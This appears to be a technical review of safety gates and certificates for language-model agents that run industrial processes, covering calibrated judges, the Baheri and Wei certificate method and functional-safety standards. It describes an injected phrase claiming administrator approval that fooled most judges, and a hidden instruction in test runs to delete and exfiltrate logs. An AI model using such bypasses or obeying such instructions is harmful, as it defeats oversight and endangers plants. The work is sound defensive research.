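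When only a limited number of misses can be tolerated, the gate should first let through the groups of commands that contain the most harmless commands per miss. No other rule that uses the same evidence can let through more harmless commands for the same number of misses. A committee of judges that adds no new information can't either, so any improvement requires better evidence.

Ray tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 malicious ones from a benchmark for software agents. Given one of each, the judges scored the malicious one higher between 66% and 86% of the time. When Ray calibrated them to miss at most 5% of malicious instructions, every judge blocked everything. The certificate was valid, but blocking everything does not require a judge. This happened because Ray used only half the examples for calibration, which left fewer than the 19 malicious ones that a 5% limit requires.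 At a limit of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of the malicious instructions and blocked 78% of the ordinary ones.

Violations are usually rare, which makes false blocks more of a problem. Suppose one command in 1,000 is a violation, and the judge catches it but also blocks 10% of the harmless commands. It then blocks about 101 commands, only one of which is a violation. Operators who see 100 false alarms for each real one will soon override the blocks. For this kind of reason, CISA asks plant owners in its guidance to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true positives.

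An attacker can invalidate a judge's calibration by altering its input. When Ray inserted a short phrase claiming an administrator's approval, the share of violations missed at a fixed threshold rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Calibration on ordinary violations doesn't protect against this, because the altered violations come from a different distribution. Engineers can allow a margin for such attacks only if they know an upper limit on their effect, and experiments with particular phrases can't establish one.

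Blocking a command also changes what the agent proposes next. Two agents could behave identically without a gate, but after a refusal one might give up while the other tries a different harmful command. Their records from running without a gate would be the same, so no analysis of those records could predict how well a gate would work on either agent.

Ray tested this by rerunning an agent under attack 949 times with each gate. A strict gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. A more lenient gate blocked 12% of calls and left 30 successful attacks, too small a change to rule out chance. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate and five only with it. For the lenient gate, 29 succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. These results are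 a reason for plant engineers to test a gate together with the model it will restrain, and to let the model react to refusals during the test.

### Certificates computed from an agent's logs

A bound on the worst that any agent could do would remain valid despite refusals and model updates. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates*, Baheri and Wei (2026) calculate such a bound from ordinary logs. The logs record how the surroundings respond to commands, and that response does not depend on which model sends them.

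Engineers first describe each situation by a few yes-or-no facts. For the tank, these could be whether the level is above 37.5%, whether the heater is on and whether the element has burnt out. They also list every situation that each command could lead to. The logs then show how often each listed outcome followed. Because these frequencies are only estimates, the method considers every set of probabilities whose total difference from them is at most

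β = √( (2/n) × ln( (2ᵏ − 2) × R / δ ) ).

Here n is the number of observations used for one combination of situation and command, k is the number of possible outcomes for that combination, and R is the number of combinations with uncertain outcomes. With confidence 1 − δ, the true probabilities lie within these limits for all combinations at once.

The calculation works backwards from the end of the task. With no steps left, the risk is 1 in a harmful situation and 0 in any other. For each earlier step, the risk in a situation is the average risk of the situations that can follow it, assuming the worst permitted command and the worst probabilities within the limits. The calculated risk is therefore at least as high as the true risk, whatever the agent chooses. If the risk at the start exceeds the target, the software forbids one command in one situation and repeats the calculation. It never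 forbids halting, so it always reaches a filter that meets the target, though that filter may permit only halting.

#### The assumptions

The certificate rests on four assumptions:

- The chosen facts capture everything about the past that affects what happens next.
- Harm is permanent, so a run that reaches it stays harmful.
- The agent can halt in any situation that is not yet harmful, and halting is safe.
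- The surroundings respond to a command in the same way whoever sends it.

The engineers must also have listed every possible outcome, and they must choose the number of observations before they look at the logs.

Software with files and permissions can come close to meeting these conditions, but this is harder for industrial plants. The tank's element stores heat that no sensor measures, so two moments with the same recorded facts can lead to different outcomes. Baheri and Wei allow for a departure η from the first assumption, which adds up to η/2 per step to the certified risk. Over ten steps, a departure of only 0.02 adds up to 10 percentage points. Halting is unsafe for a reactor that needs cooling. Limescale also slowly shifts the probabilities away from those reflected in the logs.

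#### The results

Baheri and Wei first used a small grid world whose true probabilities they knew. From 12,000 logged runs, they built a filter with a certified risk of 7.2%, while the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. They repeated the procedure on 100 fresh sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk stayed below the certified risk every time.

The second test used a simulated file system in which an agent had to make an authorised change. The 4,000 logged runs came from a careful scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A method that used the observed frequencies as probabilities therefore gave the unseen dangers a probability of zero and certified zero risk. An adversarial agent then caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's method treats an action with too few observations as able to produce any of its listed outcomes. Their filter stopped the adversary while forbidding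 only 4.2% of the combinations, and the careful agent still succeeded in 99% of runs.

Six set-ups of small Qwen2.5 language models were then run behind the same filter, without recalculating anything. Some runs contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and send them out. Without the filter, the worst set-up caused harm in 84.7% of its runs. With it, the six set-ups and the scripted agent caused no harm in a total of 1,050 runs. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.29% on the average rate of harm, and 2% on the rate for each agent, which had 150 runs.

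The filter also helped one model complete its task. At its most predictable setting, the 3-billion-parameter model tended to change permissions before getting confirmation. When the filter blocked the change and the model was asked again, it went back for the confirmation, and its success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. At the same setting, the smallest model never succeeded, with or without the filter.

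The certified risk in the file system was 0.00, probably because no permitted command had harm among its listed outcomes. If so, the result depends more on the engineers' lists than on the counts. When a permitted command has a small probability of leading to harm, the method needs a lot of data, because β shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. With ten uncertain combinations, two outcomes each and no harm in the logs, certifying a single-step risk of 1% takes about 30,000 observations of each combination, and certifying 0.1% takes about 3 million. A bound designed for rare failures would need about 530 and 5,300, respectively.

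Baheri and Wei also tested whether their facts were sufficient by checking whether the previous situation helped predict the next one. It did not in either environment. When they deleted the fact "confirmation received", the test flagged four of the seven combinations with enough data. Such a test can expose a missing fact but can't show that none is missing.

### Independence of the safety system

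In a process plant, IEC 61511 applies the principles of IEC 61508 to the safety instrumented system. The current package of all its parts, IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), dates from June, but the main part dates from 2016, before today's language models, and has no rules written for them. It requires the ordinary control system to be separate enough that its faults cannot compromise the safety functions, unless engineers build the control system to the same standard. It also caps the risk reduction that can be credited to ordinary controls at a factor of ten.

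The tank's gate is part of the ordinary control system. It uses the same level sensor and supervisory program as the language-model operator, so if the sensor sticks at 50%, the gate lets the heater burn out even though the gate was formally verified. A separate float switch with its own contactor would still cut the power. Such a switch can be assigned a safety integrity level (SIL) without any evidence about the language model.

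Even when the safety system is independent of the language model, the model affects how often that system has to act. Suppose the tank runs low once in ten years and the float switch fails on one demand in 100. The element then burns out about once in 1,000 years. If errors by the model cause the tank to run low once a year, the element burns out about once in 100 years, even though the switch is as reliable as before. Engineers who add a language model to a plant therefore need to recheck the demand rates behind the original SIL calculation.

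### Standards for AI in safety functions

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is the most specific international document in force. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. A float switch that guards a tank run by a language model falls into the second category, and a language model that writes interlock code falls into the third.

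The report describes methods and risks. Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, will set requirements for engineers to use with the existing safety standards, according to the project description in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. The specification is not finished. According to the ISO/IEC project record, the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026. BSI's scope for the series includes all types of AI, with details on machine learning, but does not name language models.

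The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 still applies, but The 61508 Association expects the third edition to be published in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The final vote on Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. The new edition sorts AI into three classes that originate in TR 5469. In that report, developers can assess class I with existing safety standards, class II needs additional methods that are already known, and class III has no known set of sufficient methods.

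The draft of Part 1 that BSI released for comment applies to class I, and to class II in combination with TS 22440. It does not list class III as covered, although the computer running class III software can have a SIL. A language model that interprets free text would most likely fall into class III, because anyone can prove so little about it. A plant could then run the model on SIL-rated hardware but could not claim a SIL for its answers. A small verified network with a few sensor inputs is much more likely to reach class II.

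#### Tool qualification

When a language model only helps to develop a safety function, the standards treat it as a tool. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 sets the strictest requirements for tools that can put an error into the running program, such as compilers, and the next strictest for tools that can only fail to reveal an error, such as model checkers. The third edition adds requirements for development tools. It also clarifies the role of formal methods in every phase of software development, according to IEC's summary of the changes to Part 3 (IEC, 2026). IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3 has a mandatory annex on classifying tools and planning their qualification.

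A language model that writes interlock code can introduce errors into it. Qualifying the model would be difficult because its behaviour has no specification and changes with each version. It makes more sense to treat its code like an unknown programmer's and to qualify the verifier and the compiler, which are already part of the trusted base of a code proof.

Tan applied this approach to the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. A language model wrote the program that defines the shape, and fixed code accepted the result only after it passed 23 checks. Established software then calculated the stresses. The values looked favourable, but the evidence that the calculation was fine-grained enough did not meet the standard set in advance, so the system referred the question to an engineer. Tan also warns that a tool is not validated just because it always gives the same output, and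 that validation is not the same as formal qualification.

### Law and official guidance

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), due to replace the older directive from 20 January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning. The regulation doesn't name language models. A model that keeps learning in use would clearly count as self-evolving, but it is less clear whether one with fixed weights would. The regulation covers only machinery, and other laws cover much of a chemical plant, such as its pressure vessels.

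In voluntary guidance, still in its first version, CISA and its partner agencies go further than these documents by specifically advising against using language models for safety decisions. They also warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure, and that current AI standards mostly address office computing. They recommend testing on separate equipment first, keeping a person involved wherever AI actively controls a plant, and setting performance thresholds below which the plant returns to conventional control.

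Such thresholds work well for frequent decisions. If a judge scores a hundred commands a day and its error rate rises from 1% to 10%, daily errors rise from about one to ten, and staff can notice within days. But after the same deterioration, a safety function with one demand a year would take ten years on average to show its first failure, and that failure could be the accident the function was meant to prevent.
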